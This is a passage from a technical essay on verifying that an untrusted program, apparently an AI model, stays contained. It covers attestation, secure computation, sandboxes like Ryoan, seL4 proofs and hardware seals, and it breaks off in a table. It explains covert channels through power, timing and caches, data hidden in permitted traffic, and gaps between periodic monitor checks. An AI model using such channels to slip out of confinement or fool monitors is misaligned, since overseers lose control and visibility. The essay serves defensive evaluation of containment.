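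Terrisse then found a different flaw, described in *Disproving and partially fixing a fully homomorphic encryption scheme with perfect secrecy*. Liang's proof covers each ciphertext on its own, but the key never changes, so comparing ciphertexts from different stages of the run can reveal something about the data. Terrisse wrote to Liang but received no answer confirming the flaw.

Terrisse's partial repair gives the key to one party and the ciphertext to another, and both update what they hold without communicating. It works for a family of operations called Clifford gates but not for the T gate, at least without extra quantum bits, and Clifford gates alone are not enough to run every program. The repair requires the two parties to stay separate, so it loses the main advantage of using one machine.

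Yu, Pérez-Delgado and Fitzsimons (2014), in *Limitations on information theoretically secure quantum homomorphic encryption*, had already proved that no efficient scheme can combine perfect secrecy, guaranteed correct results and the ability to compute any function. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Under perfect secrecy, the evaluator's part of the system contains no information about the input, so all of that information stays with the owner.
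2. The evaluator's reply therefore serves only to tell the owner's decryption procedure which function to apply.
3. By a theorem of quantum mechanics, the replies for two different functions must be perfectly distinguishable.
4. The reply must therefore be long enough to single out one function from all those the scheme permits.

There are (2ⁿ)! reversible functions on *n* bits, so the reply needs at least log₂((2ⁿ)!) quantum bits. That is about 8,800 for 10 bits of input and about 19 million for 20 bits. A scheme can avoid this bound by giving up perfect secrecy, occasionally giving wrong results, or permitting fewer functions. *Further Limitations on Information-Theoretically Secure Quantum Homomorphic Encryption* (2018) extends the bound to schemes with imperfect secrecy.

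A box may need only one function, the public interpreter, so the length of the reply is perhaps not the main obstacle. The first step of the proof is a bigger problem, because Yu and colleagues conclude that the computation has to happen on the owner's side, which would mean that the owner's machine runs the untrusted program. Multi-party computation avoids the theorem because several evaluators exchange messages during the run.

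### Trusting the parties to stay apart

Chaum writes in *The Spymasters Double-Agent Problem* that every solution to multi-party computation relies on either public-key cryptography or a limit on collusion. He and his colleagues state the second assumption in their 1988 proof, where reliable participants "do not leak secret information to other participants". With three machines, the owner has to trust that no two operators pooled their shares, that all three followed the protocol, and that nobody else observed two machines at once.

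The last condition is easy to overlook. Suppose the owner splits a secret bit into two random bits that match if the secret is 0 and differ if it is 1, and stores each on a separate machine that uses one extra watt while storing a 1. Each machine's power use alone reveals nothing about the secret. But a meter shared by both machines shows one extra watt when the secret is 1, and either none or two when it is 0. An untrusted program that controls the secret bit can therefore use the meter to send a message. Terrisse's demonstration had this weakness because all the shares were in one computer, whose heat and power use could depend on all of them. Terrisse acknowledges that a real box would need separate sites.

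The program cannot persuade an operator to collude, because a single operator sees only random numbers. Operators can still collude for their own reasons, and this would probably go undetected. With enough honest parties, the protocol can catch or correct false messages, as in the example with four machines. But if two operators follow every instruction and also compare shares over the telephone, the protocol's messages and answer do not change, so a clean record of the run has a strength of 1 as evidence that the operators stayed apart.

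A leaked share may not be enough to prove which server leaked it. In *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications*, Goyal, Song and Srinivasan imagine a buyer who advertises for shares of a customer's secret. If a server sells its share, the customer cannot prove it in court, because the customer created all the shares and could have produced the leaked one. They solve this by including in each server's share something the customer does not know, so that a leaked share can incriminate the server but the customer cannot forge the evidence. They extend this to computation by making the intermediate shares traceable too.

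*Towards Public Tracing* (Dey, Hajra and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for one trusted tracer and lets anyone check the evidence. This is a useful deterrent, but tracing starts only when somebody obtains what the colluders produced. Goyal and colleagues say that there is no hope of identifying a traitor if the leaked shares never reach the tracer. They also leave to later work the case where the buyer and the servers run a joint protocol to extract the secret. Their guarantee against false accusations covers only customers with limited computing power, so the evidence again depends on a hardness assumption, though the secrecy does not.

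An owner can also combine non-collusion with cryptography. Chaum's protocol in *The Spymasters Double-Agent Problem* is unconditionally secure against a colluding minority of the parties and relies on cryptography only against a majority. To learn the secrets, an attacker would need both a colluding majority and a way to break the cryptography.

None of this is enough for an owner and a foreign inspector who trust nobody else. One of the two will control at least half the machines, however many they use. If it is the owner, the inspector has to trust that the owner kept those machines apart, and if it is the inspector, the inspector may be able to combine the shares and read the owner's program. Ben-Or and colleagues proved that no protocol can protect every computation against half the parties. The owner and the inspector therefore need a third operator whom both trust not to side with the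 other, and a fourth if any one operator might send false messages.

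## Remote attestation: a signed report of what a machine is running

An owner and an inspector who distrust each other need a third party they both trust, which in remote attestation is usually a chip's maker. The chip uses a secret key to sign a report on the machine's hardware and software, and anyone can check the signature remotely. Intel and AMD offer this on many of their server processors, and Nvidia on its recent AI chips.

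A remote attestation report can be good evidence of which software a machine started. It is evidence of containment only if that software stops the untrusted program from sending anything out, which ordinary enclaves do not require.

### Who does what

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. The Internet Engineering Task Force published this document in 2023 as RFC 9334, for information rather than as a formal standard. It describes these roles:

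- The attester is the machine that produces the report.
- The relying party is the person or system that acts on the result, such as a hospital deciding whether to send patient records to the machine.
- The "Verifier" checks the report on the relying party's behalf. The name is confusing, because the person who wants to know whether the computation stayed isolated is the relying party. "Checking service" is clearer.
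- The endorser, usually the chip's maker, vouches that the machine can measure its software correctly and protect its key.
- The reference value provider, often also a manufacturer, supplies the hashes that a good report should contain.

One organisation can have several roles. Intel makes processors, endorses them, supplies some of the reference values and runs a checking service.

### Measured boot

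A computer starts in stages. A small program in read-only memory loads a bootloader, which loads the core of the operating system, the kernel. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before starting it and adds the hash to a register, a small protected memory that software can extend but not overwrite:

new register = H(old register ‖ H(component)).

H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined end to end". The register starts at zero. On Intel's current enclaves it holds 384 bits.

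A toy version can use small numbers instead of hashes. It multiplies the old register value by 10, adds the component's number, and keeps the remainder after division by 97.

| What the machine loads | After firmware | After next component | Final register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware 12, bootloader 35, kernel 71 | 12 | 58 | 69 |
| Firmware 12, altered bootloader 36, kernel 71 | 12 | 59 | 79 |
| Firmware 12, kernel 71, bootloader 35 | 12 | 94 | 5 |

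The final value depends on every component and on their order. In the toy version, someone who altered the bootloader could hide the change by loading a kernel with the number 61, which brings the register back to 69. With a good 384-bit hash, nobody can feasibly find a component that does this.

An altered bootloader can start any kernel and record a false hash for it, but it can't remove its own hash, because the earlier stage recorded that before the bootloader ran. Nothing measures the program in read-only memory, so the relying party has to rely on the endorser's claims about it. Birkholz and colleagues call such a component a root of trust.

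### Challenge, signature and certificates

A dishonest operator could save a good report and present it again after changing the software. To prevent this, the relying party sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, which the machine includes in the signed report. An operator with a trillion old reports would have about a 1 in 2^216 chance of holding one with the right 256-bit nonce.

The nonce shows that the machine signed the report after receiving the challenge, but not when it took the measurements. Birkholz and colleagues note that the measurements may be much older than the signature, so a report signed this morning can describe software that started two months ago.

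The report may also be genuine but come from a different machine than the one the customer is connected to. The usual remedy is to put a hash of the connection's public key in the report, so the customer can check that the two match. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) points out that this fails if a device in between ends the encrypted connection and starts a new one. Many data centres use such devices to spread requests among their servers.

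The customer then checks who made the signing key. On an Intel processor, the chain runs as follows:

1. Intel's root key signs an intermediate certificate, whose key signs a certificate for this particular processor.
2. The processor's certified key signs a second key, the attestation key.
3. The attestation key signs the report.

The customer checks each signature and confirms that Intel has not revoked any of the certificates. AMD's certificate chain for SEV-SNP enclaves leads from AMD's root to a key belonging to one chip. Both chains depend on public-key signatures, so the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 could undermine attestation if they affect the schemes these chips use.

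Finally, the customer compares the measurements with reference values. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (CENSUS, 2025) describes a test on Google's cloud in which the security company built its own Ubuntu Linux image and calculated expected register values before starting a machine from it. One register matched exactly. CENSUS did not try to predict another, which is harder to reproduce because its value varies with events during startup.

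### Checking a processor and an AI chip together

A large AI model runs mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which a processor's own report does not cover. Intel (2026) documents a combined check for its TDX enclaves, which protect a whole virtual machine, and up to eight Nvidia GPUs of the Hopper or Blackwell generation. With some details from CENSUS's tests, it works like this:

1. The checking service or the customer supplies a nonce.
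2. Software in the virtual machine asks the processor for a report. This contains hashes of the TDX module (Intel's code for keeping virtual machines apart), of the virtual machine's initial contents and of what it loaded as it started.
3. A small Intel enclave outside the virtual machine, the quoting enclave, signs this report.
4. Nvidia's driver collects a signed report from each GPU on its firmware and settings.
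5. The virtual machine sends everything to Intel's checking service, which checks the processor's report itself and forwards the GPU reports to Nvidia's.
6. Nvidia's service compares them with its reference values and returns a signed result. Intel's service includes this in its own signed result.
7. The customer checks the signatures, the nonce and the measurements.

After the report passes the check, the customer's side often releases a decryption key. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design in which the model stays encrypted until a key server accepts the result of the check, and the machine decrypts it only inside protected memory.

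Intel's sample result covers Blackwell GPUs with debugging switched off and firmware that matches Nvidia's references. The GPUs' entries contain the same nonce. Spina and colleagues require the GPU's nonce to be derivable from the same inputs as the processor's, which stops an operator from substituting a report from a GPU in another machine.

A validly signed report can show that a machine has an unsafe setting, so customers need to check the report's contents as well as its signature. For example, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) describes a debug mode in which the host can read the virtual machine's private memory. The report's signature is still valid in this mode, and a field shows that debugging is on. A customer who ignores that field could trust a virtual machine that isn't shielded from the host.

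A draft by engineers at Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia proposes a common format for the results of combined checks on Microsoft's cloud. The customer should release secrets only if every component passes. The draft assumes that nobody adds a GPU after the check and that the GPUs do not share confidential data directly with one another. The second assumption is restrictive for large models, which operators usually split across several GPUs with fast links between them.

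### From the report to containment

A customer who has a valid report and wants to conclude that a program was contained needs five claims to be true.

| Claim | Whom the customer trusts | Would the report look different if the claim were false? |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is genuine | Its maker | Yes, unless the fake has a certified key |
| Nobody else can sign with the chip's key | The maker and whoever guards the machine | No |
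| The machine started the expected software | The suppliers of the root of trust and the reference values | Yes |
| The software stayed unchanged while it ran | The designers of the enclave and the software | No, unless something measures it again |
| The software confines the untrusted program | Its authors and auditors | No |

The report is therefore strong evidence against some failures and no evidence against others. Suppose an operator who loads the wrong software can produce a valid report in 1 case out of 1,000, and an honest operator always can. A valid report then has a strength of 1,000 against that failure. But if the expected software has a hole through which the program can send data, a leaking run and a contained run produce the same report, so the report's strength against that leak is 1.

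### Trust in the makers

In April 2025, CENSUS tested an early version of Google's service, with Intel processors and Nvidia H100 GPUs, and found that the checks generally worked as intended. But Intel can derive the private key that certifies a processor's attestation key, so it could sign a falsified report that would pass every check. CENSUS considers this unlikely, though a foreign inspector who thinks the US government might pressure Intel could reasonably be more worried.

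Customers can choose how many other organisations to trust. CENSUS checked the processor's report in two ways, through Intel's checking service and by verifying the certificates and measurements directly. The direct method takes more work but doesn't require trusting the service. A customer who uses the service still has to compare its answer with the original report. CENSUS found a bug in testing that showed why this comparison matters, and reported it to Intel.

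Spina and colleagues propose that every attestation result show which kind of trust it requires. The customer may rely on the chip maker's certificates alone, on a service that the cloud provider also runs, or on a service that the chip maker runs. When the combined check uses the online services, the customer relies on both Intel's and Nvidia's. Nvidia also offers a checker that runs locally, but Intel notes that this checker still gets its reference values and certificate information from Nvidia.

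A chip's maker and its operator can be the same company. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes attestation standards, notes that cloud companies increasingly make their own chips. An inspector who suspects such a company would have to rely on that company's own endorsement of the chip.

### Physical access

In 2025, academic researchers with physical access to the machines undermined attestation reports from current enclaves. Intel and AMD replied that such attacks fall outside their published threat models, which state what kinds of attacker a product is meant to resist. A draft framework from May 2026 by Spina and colleagues still excludes physical attacks and relies on the cloud provider's security to prevent them.

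This may be reasonable for a hospital that rents machines from a large cloud company, since the company guards its buildings and has little reason to attack its customers. It is a serious gap for an inspector who suspects the operator, because the operator owns the machine and can spend months alone with it.

Someone who obtains a chip's signing key can sign a false report about any software. Verifiers cannot tell that report from a true one until the maker learns of the theft and revokes the certificate.

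A relying party can reduce the risk by accepting reports only from particular machines. Birkholz and colleagues recommend this where physical possession matters, since a customer may trust a device on its own premises but not the same model elsewhere. Kostal and colleagues include an identifier for the physical machine in their format. An inspector could record each machine's identifier at installation and have the machine guarded or sealed in a protective housing. The report would then show which machine produced it, and the guards or housing would provide the evidence that nobody had tampered with that machine.

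### What the hash stands for

A matching hash shows only that the machine started a particular piece of software, so someone still has to find out what that software does. CENSUS rebuilt Intel's quoting enclave from public source code and got the expected hash. At the time, nobody outside Intel could do the same for the TDX module, because Intel had published no instructions or tools for it. Google let customers check a hash of the virtual machine's initial firmware but did not release the source, so customers had to trust the firmware or reverse-engineer it.

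CENSUS also found that the GPU's report covers the firmware that the GPU runs but not the integrity of the driver that loads it. A compromised driver could undermine the encrypted link between the processor and the GPU, so the customer needs the processor's measurements to cover the driver. The sample result in Intel's 2026 documentation lists the driver's version number, but this does not replace measuring the driver.

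Trusted Computing Group argues that a software hash is meaningful only when tied to something like an audit. If a government forces a cloud provider to deploy a compromised version, the check will still pass for a customer who has only a hash and the provider's word that it is correct. One remedy is to have a trusted auditor examine the software once for all customers. Another is to publish the software and record each release in a transparency log, a public list that the operator can add to but can't secretly remove anything from.

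A public log of software releases usually hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains. If the log has 2^20 entries (about a million), anyone can check that a release is in it using 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes at 256 bits each. Changing an old entry changes the final hash, so anyone who saved the earlier hash can detect the change. The operator could still show one log to a customer and a different one to researchers, so independent observers should compare final hashes.

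Apple uses a transparency log for Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple records every production release in the log and publishes the software for researchers to inspect. A user's device sends its request only to servers that attest to running software recorded in the log. To attack one user with a special version, Apple would have to put that version in the log, where researchers might find it.

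A public log improves on an unexplained hash because an operator who deploys harmful software has to leave a public record of it. But as the Trusted Computing Group notes, a log doesn't guarantee that anyone has inspected its contents. It also covers only the machines that attest, so it would not reveal a second copy of a model on an ordinary server.

### Changes after startup

Spina and colleagues, from the US research organisation MITRE and the companies Fr0ntierX and Invary, object that most attestation happens only at startup. A machine can pass the check and then load unauthorised code or start sending data out, and its startup measurements won't change.

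The framework repeatedly checks the hardware and its firmware, the software the machine has loaded, and the machine's behaviour while it runs. To check behaviour, software inside the protected region looks for unexpected programs, outgoing connections that are not on an approved list, and changes to important parts of the kernel. The suggested interval between checks is 60 seconds. If a check fails or the machine sends nothing for two intervals, the customer's systems withdraw its access to keys and data.

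Over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, a program could send 7.5 gigabytes in the 60 seconds between two checks. If a change to the kernel lasts 10 seconds and starts at a random moment, an instantaneous check every 60 seconds has a 1 in 6 chance of detecting it. An attacker who knows the schedule can avoid the checks. Monitoring individual connections and blocking unapproved ones, which the framework also describes, protects better than periodic measurement alone.

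The monitor also has to be trustworthy. It sends signed verdicts instead of raw evidence, which protects the customer's data and saves bandwidth, but a misconfigured or altered monitor could sign false passes. Spina and colleagues suggest measuring the monitor's configuration too.

Even a monitor that works as designed can't detect data hidden in permitted requests or in their timing, as the draft acknowledges. The draft's check that an AI model has the intended weights would not catch this either, and neither would a proof of inference. The approved list of connections limits where a program can send information but leaves it considerable freedom in what to send.

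### Enclaves protect in the wrong direction

Enclaves shield a program from the host but do not stop it from sending data out, even when the full combined check passes. NVIDIA's design protects models and data from an untrusted host but does not cover flaws in the application or the security of its network connections.

For attestation to support containment, the measured software has to include a confining layer that runs the untrusted program and controls everything the program can send. The customer then needs to trust the confining layer but not the program inside it.

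*Ryoan* (Hunt, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) describes an early design of this kind. It considers a user who wants a company to process private data, for example to scan emails for viruses, but trusts neither the company's program nor the owner of the machine. The company and the owner may be working together. An enclave alone would be little use, because the program could pass the emails to the machine's owner.

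Ryoan runs the untrusted program, called a module, in a sandbox inside the enclave. The sandbox is based on Google's Native Client, which examines a program's instructions before running it and rejects any program that could reach outside its own memory. The processor attests to the sandbox's hash, and the sandbox checks that the module is signed by the right company. The user can therefore rely on the confinement without seeing the module's code.

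A module goes through these stages:

1. It starts up with access to files and the network, so that it can load things like a virus database. It has not yet received any of the user's data.
2. It announces that it is ready. The sandbox reads one complete request from the user and cuts off the module's access to the operating system.
3. The module processes the request, using only a temporary file system in memory.
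4. The sandbox pads or shortens the output to a length that depends only on the length of the input, encrypts it and passes it on.
5. The sandbox erases everything the module has changed and returns it to its state before the request.

The last stage prevents the module from collecting secrets across requests, similar to Lampson's rule that a confined program must keep no memory between calls. Restarting the module for each request would be slow, since loading the virus database takes about 24 seconds and processing an email takes about an eighth of a second. Instead, Ryoan saves a copy of the module's memory before the first request and restores only the parts that changed after each one.

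Several companies' modules can work on the same request. In one example, a genetics company's module extracts health features from a user's data and sends them to another company's prediction program. The sandbox labels the data to show whose secrets it contains. A module can remove only its own company's label, so the prediction program can't release the user's data or the genetics company's methods.

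### What Ryoan leaves open

The module can still leak information through timing, because it controls when it finishes. With eight fixed finishing times, it can leak up to 3 bits per request. Hunt and colleagues left a version with a single fixed finishing time to later work.

They also warn that a module with access to random numbers can leak an entire secret over many requests. Suppose a user repeatedly submits the same 128-bit secret, and the module can finish at any of 256 distinguishable times. On each request, the module can pick one of the 128 positions at random and use its finishing time to send the position and the bit there, since 128 × 2 = 256. An observer would need about 700 requests on average to collect all 128 bits, even though the module remembers nothing between requests. Without random numbers or memory, the module would send the same message every time.

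Ryoan does not deal with leaks through the hardware, such as a module's effect on a cache that it shares with other programs. Hunt and colleagues say that the known leaks of this kind compromise Ryoan's security goals and that chip designers need to fix them. A report confirming that a machine runs Ryoan is therefore evidence that the module cannot write to the network or choose the length of its output, but not that it cannot signal to the machine's owner through the processor. This is a large gap because the owner is one of the people Ryoan is meant to keep the data from.

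Ryoan's confinement also takes computing time. In tests that combined real hardware with emulation, image recognition took 27% longer than on ordinary Linux. A health analysis with very little computation per request took 419% longer, because the fixed work of copying, padding and resetting made up most of the total. Ryoan still takes far less computing time than homomorphic encryption, though none of the tests involved a large language model.

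The user also has to trust that the sandbox has no bug that would let a module escape. Hunt and colleagues rely on Native Client's existing safeguards to prevent this. A mathematical proof that the sandbox code confines modules correctly would justify more trust, and the processor could attest to the hash of the proven code in the same way.

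## Mathematical proofs that isolation software works

A single bug in the software that keeps programs apart can let an untrusted program escape. Testers can run the software a million times without trying the sequence of commands that triggers the bug. Formal verification can rule such bugs out. Researchers write a specification, an exact mathematical statement of what the software should do, and prove that the code meets it for every possible input.

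A proof about a real operating system is too long to check reliably by hand, so researchers write it in a proof assistant, a program that accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by the rules of logic. Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL* explains that usually only a small part of the assistant's code can create a theorem. A mistake elsewhere in the code then can't make the assistant accept a false theorem.

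### Proving isolation one step at a time

Noninterference compares whole runs of a system, and the number of possible runs is unlimited, so proofs usually reduce the problem to single steps. If two states of the machine look the same to an outsider before a step, they must still look the same after it. When every possible step passes this test, every sequence of steps does too.

Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* illustrates the idea with a machine that has one public register and one private register. An outsider sees only the public one. Suppose the public register holds 0 and the private register holds 0 or 1.

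| Instruction | Public register afterwards, if private was 0 | Public register afterwards, if private was 1 | Can the outsider tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to public | 1 | 1 | No |
| Copy public into private | 0 | 0 | No |
| Set public to 1 if private is 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |

The third instruction leaks one bit. An actual proof uses variables instead of particular numbers, so it covers every pair of matching states at once.

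### The seL4 kernel

The best-known verified isolation software is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel does only a few basic jobs, such as dividing up memory, scheduling programs and passing messages, and leaves drivers and file systems to ordinary programs outside it. The paper *seL4*, by Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, describes the third of the kernel's three main proofs and gives the effort each one took.

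| Year | What researchers proved | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Functional correctness: the C code does only what the specification allows | 25 person-years |
| 2011 | Integrity: a program can change only what it has authority to change | 10 person-months |
| 2013 | Information flow: information passes between groups of programs only as the policy allows | 51 person-months |

By 2013 the kernel had 8,830 lines of C, so the three proofs together took about one person-month for every 24 lines. The information-flow proof alone is 27,756 lines long.

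The first proof shows that everything the C code can do is something the specification permits:

behaviours(C code) ⊆ behaviours(specification).

The researchers could then prove isolation for the specification, which is much simpler than the code, and apply the result to the code. Murray and colleagues estimate that this reduced the work about tenfold.

The result did not automatically carry over to the C code, because a product can leak even when its design satisfies an isolation policy, as Clarkson and Schneider's example of a secret bit showed. The early seL4 specification had this weakness because it left open some choices that the C code made by looking at internal data. The team spent about 23 of the 51 person-months making the specification more exact, until user programs could no longer see the result of any open choice.

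The 2013 proof assumes that all the programs are malicious, work together, and know the kernel's code. The programs run in partitions, which take turns on the processor according to a fixed schedule. A policy lists which partitions may send information to which others.

While working on the proof, the researchers found possible channels that surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. Programs in seL4 use capabilities, unforgeable tokens that give access to an object such as a block of memory. The kernel deletes an object when the last capability to it disappears. A program that gave up its capability could therefore tell whether another partition still held one. The solution is to keep a spare copy of every shared capability where no partition can reach it, so that no program gives up the last one.

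### What the seL4 proofs assume

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions under which the theorems apply to a real machine. The main ones are:

- The hardware behaves as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct, including the code that manages caches.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right initial state.
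- No device misuses direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device read and write memory without going through the processor.
- The hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow.

The last condition applies only to the proof that secrets do not leak, and seL4's developers say that this condition does not hold. The proof covers storage channels inside the kernel but not timing channels.

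The 2013 proof also assumes a single processor and requires the operator to switch off all interrupts except the timer's. Those restrictions were normal for high-security systems of the time but are awkward for a large AI model, which runs on many processors and on graphics chips that depend on DMA. The seL4 project also warns that not every proof applies to every platform and configuration, so a buyer of a product advertised as using seL4 still has to find out which version it uses and how the maker set it up.

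The original proofs also required trust in the compiler. Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a further proof that the kernel's binary correctly implements its C code, which removes this requirement on some processors. If a corrupt compiler of the kind Thompson described added a backdoor to the kernel, this proof would fail.

### Time protection

Timing is a serious omission for anyone who wants containment. *Time Protection* (2018) says that separating programs in memory is a solved problem, citing seL4, but that separating them in time is not.

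Much of the timing leakage between partitions comes from caches, small fast memories that hold recently used data. When one partition uses part of a cache, it pushes out data belonging to the next partition, which slows some of that partition's memory accesses. If a cache has 64 sections and the partitions switch 100 times a second, a program that chooses which sections to disturb could send up to 64 × 100 = 6,400 bits a second, ignoring noise.

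Time protection is a set of operating-system measures against timing leaks. The kernel divides shared caches between partitions, clears the processor core's own caches at every switch between partitions, and makes each switch take a fixed amount of time. Otherwise, the time taken to clear the caches could leak information.

Sison (2026) recounts tests by Ge, who found no way to clear many of the internal memories on the x86 and ARM processors examined. Some of these memories could not be disabled either, so no operating system could close the channel. Making context switches take a fixed time worked fairly well in those tests, even though no processor had hardware support for it.

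The proofs are still incomplete. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind much of this work, lists a grant for verifying time protection from 2019 to 2021 on its project page, *Time Protection*. In *Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by Operating Systems*, Sison, Buckley and colleagues worked out the requirements an operating system would have to meet to prevent timing channels. The group has since been building those requirements into seL4's existing proofs, and in June 2026 Sison gave a talk called *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*.

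One obstacle is that two programs can compute the same results while using different memory addresses. The 2009 proof compares the behavior of the specification and the code, but a cache channel depends on which addresses the code touches. *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, an undergraduate thesis by Thomas Liang (2025), demonstrates a way to extend the proof to addresses on a small part of the C code and argues that it will work for the rest. Even a complete proof would depend on the chip maker's promise that clearing a hardware component removes everything that could affect later timing.

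### The HACMS attack tests

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested verified software against hired attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. The test vehicles included a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a pilot. At the start of the programme, the attackers could take over the quadcopter.

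The engineers then rebuilt the vehicles' software in separate parts. On the helicopter, seL4 kept the parts from interfering with one another. The proofs covered the kernel, but not all of the helicopter's software. Some of the other new code was in languages that rule out common memory errors. Unverified software, including a copy of Linux that handled the camera, ran in its own partition.

DARPA gave the attackers control of that partition, including during a flight. They failed to break out of it or disturb the flight.

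This is a harder test than most commercial software faces, but a failed attack is only moderate evidence of isolation. If a team this good would find an existing hole 70% of the time, its failure is about 3 times (1/0.3) as likely when there is no hole as when there is one. The attackers were also trying to seize control of the aircraft, so their failure is little evidence about whether a program in the camera's partition could have leaked a secret through timing.

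### Verified isolation in commercial clouds

Cloud companies rent out virtual machines and rely on a program called a hypervisor to keep them apart. A full hypervisor is usually too large to verify. In *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) divided KVM, a widely used hypervisor, into a small core and untrusted services. They then proved security properties of the whole hypervisor by verifying the core. Zhou (2024) describes VERISMO, a verified module that protects virtual machines even from the hypervisor.

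Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine takes a similar approach in a commercial product. The existing hypervisor still determines which virtual machines to create and when to run them, but it can no longer access customers' data directly. It must send requests to the engine, which checks each one before acting. Amazon's engineers wrote the engine in a restricted form of the programming language Rust that is easier to reason about.

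Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, announced about 260,000 lines of models and proofs and said they established correct behaviour for "all operations". By 2026 the total was about 330,000 lines, but Becker, Chong and colleagues describe a narrower scope. Their proofs cover the main operations for managing virtual machines, power management, various utility operations and part of the handling of memory faults and similar events. They do not yet cover attached devices or most interrupt handling. The later description is more specific and probably more reliable.

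Saidi reports in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the engine is now available on all Amazon cloud machines with the company's Graviton5 processor. Amazon has proved confidentiality and integrity for customers' virtual machines, apart from permitted flows of information. The proof assumes that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. Amazon does not claim protection against timing channels in any of these announcements. The engine separates customers from one another and from the hypervisor, so it does not confine a program that has an ordinary internet connection.

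A more basic problem is that outsiders cannot yet check the proof. Saidi says Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs, but as of 5 December 2026 it does not appear to have done so. Amazon has published its general verification tools, which help people judge the method but not this result. Its customers therefore have to trust Amazon, whereas anyone can download seL4's proofs and check them with the proof assistant.

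### The cost of proofs written with AI

Some isolation software is now simple enough to prove correct mostly automatically. *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System* (2025) concerns LFI, a sandbox that checks a program's instructions before accepting it, as Ryoan's sandbox does. Earlier versions had mistakes because the developers had not realised all the ways that certain permitted instructions could change registers. The checker now comes with a proof that no program it accepts can read memory outside its sandbox.

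AI models have greatly reduced the work of writing proofs for larger programs. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that Anthropic's Claude Code could complete many complex steps but still needed an expert to manage the project. Lean FRO (2026), which develops the proof assistant Lean, reports that Ilya Sergey used Claude to verify part of the safety checking for a programming language. The project's 39,000 lines took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five or six months without AI, but Sergey still had to supply the new proof strategies.

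Later projects in 2026 were far larger:

- Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. That is about 1.5 million lines of proof per library.
- Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a proof, made with AI models and expert guidance, about everything a Linux program does from start to finish.
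- Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents to prove security properties of the encryption library behind the messaging app Signal. The proofs have about 6.5 million lines.

None of these three projects proved that an operating system keeps programs apart, so they do not directly show how much work an information-flow proof like seL4's would take today. But they make it likely that the amount of work has fallen a lot.

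Lean checks the 6.5 million lines of proof, so nobody needs to read them. But the Signal proofs also depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor, which people have to trust. That is almost three times the length of seL4's C code. If a specification leaves out a channel, AI agents can produce a valid proof that ignores it. As proofs become easier to produce, much of the remaining work shifts to deciding what to prove and checking the assumptions.

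### The model and the silicon

Critics often object, correctly, that a proof concerns a mathematical model, whereas the untrusted program runs on physical hardware. Murray and colleagues give the example of moving seL4 to a processor with extra registers that the kernel never reads or clears. One partition could leave a message in those registers for the next, and the proof might still succeed.

Errors can also lie in the unverified software that a verified program runs on. The blog kirancodes describes how automated tests of a verified data-compression program found a memory error in the software that Lean programs need to run.

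The proof still has value despite this objection. Murray and colleagues list three ways in which published security proofs have failed: the reasoning was wrong, the assumptions were unrealistic, or the property was weaker than people thought. Machine checking almost eliminates errors in reasoning. Evaluators can then examine a short list of assumptions and a precise statement of the property, which is much easier than examining every line of a kernel in every possible state.

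A public proof is also evidence about the design that a suspicious inspector can check on their own computer. If the code did not meet its specification, the proof assistant would almost certainly reject the proof. Unlike the record of a single run, the proof covers every possible run.

Checking the proof gives the same result whether or not a particular machine has leaked data, so it provides no evidence about hardware faults or tampering (a likelihood ratio of 1). An inspector needs other evidence that the proven code was running, such as a remote attestation report containing that code's hash. Tests can compare the chip's behaviour with the hardware model used in the proof, but they can cover only some of the possible cases. If the operator has had unsupervised access to the machine, the inspector also needs a way to tell whether anyone has opened or altered it.

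## Tamper-evident hardware

An inspector who returns to a machine after months away can look for signs that somebody has opened its case or changed a component. Engineers distinguish four properties of a case, though vendors often mix up the terms:

- A tamper-resistant case is hard to open.
- A tamper-evident case keeps a trace of an intrusion that an inspector can find afterwards.
- A tamper-detecting case has sensors that react while the intrusion is happening.
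- A tamper-responding case also acts on the sensors' signal, usually by erasing secret keys or disabling the device.

A case can be tamper-evident without being tamper-resistant. *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) compares seals with locks and burglar alarms. A lock delays an intruder and an alarm summons a guard, but a seal does neither and is often easy to break. A seal records an intrusion by breaking, and it is useful because the break is hard to repair.

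### The levels of FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3, NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), is the US standard for devices that hold encryption keys. It has four levels and covers eleven areas, including physical security. The table combines the summaries in atsec's *FIPS 140-3 overview* (2019) and AMD's *Physical Security*.

| Level | Main physical requirements | Property |
|---|---|---|
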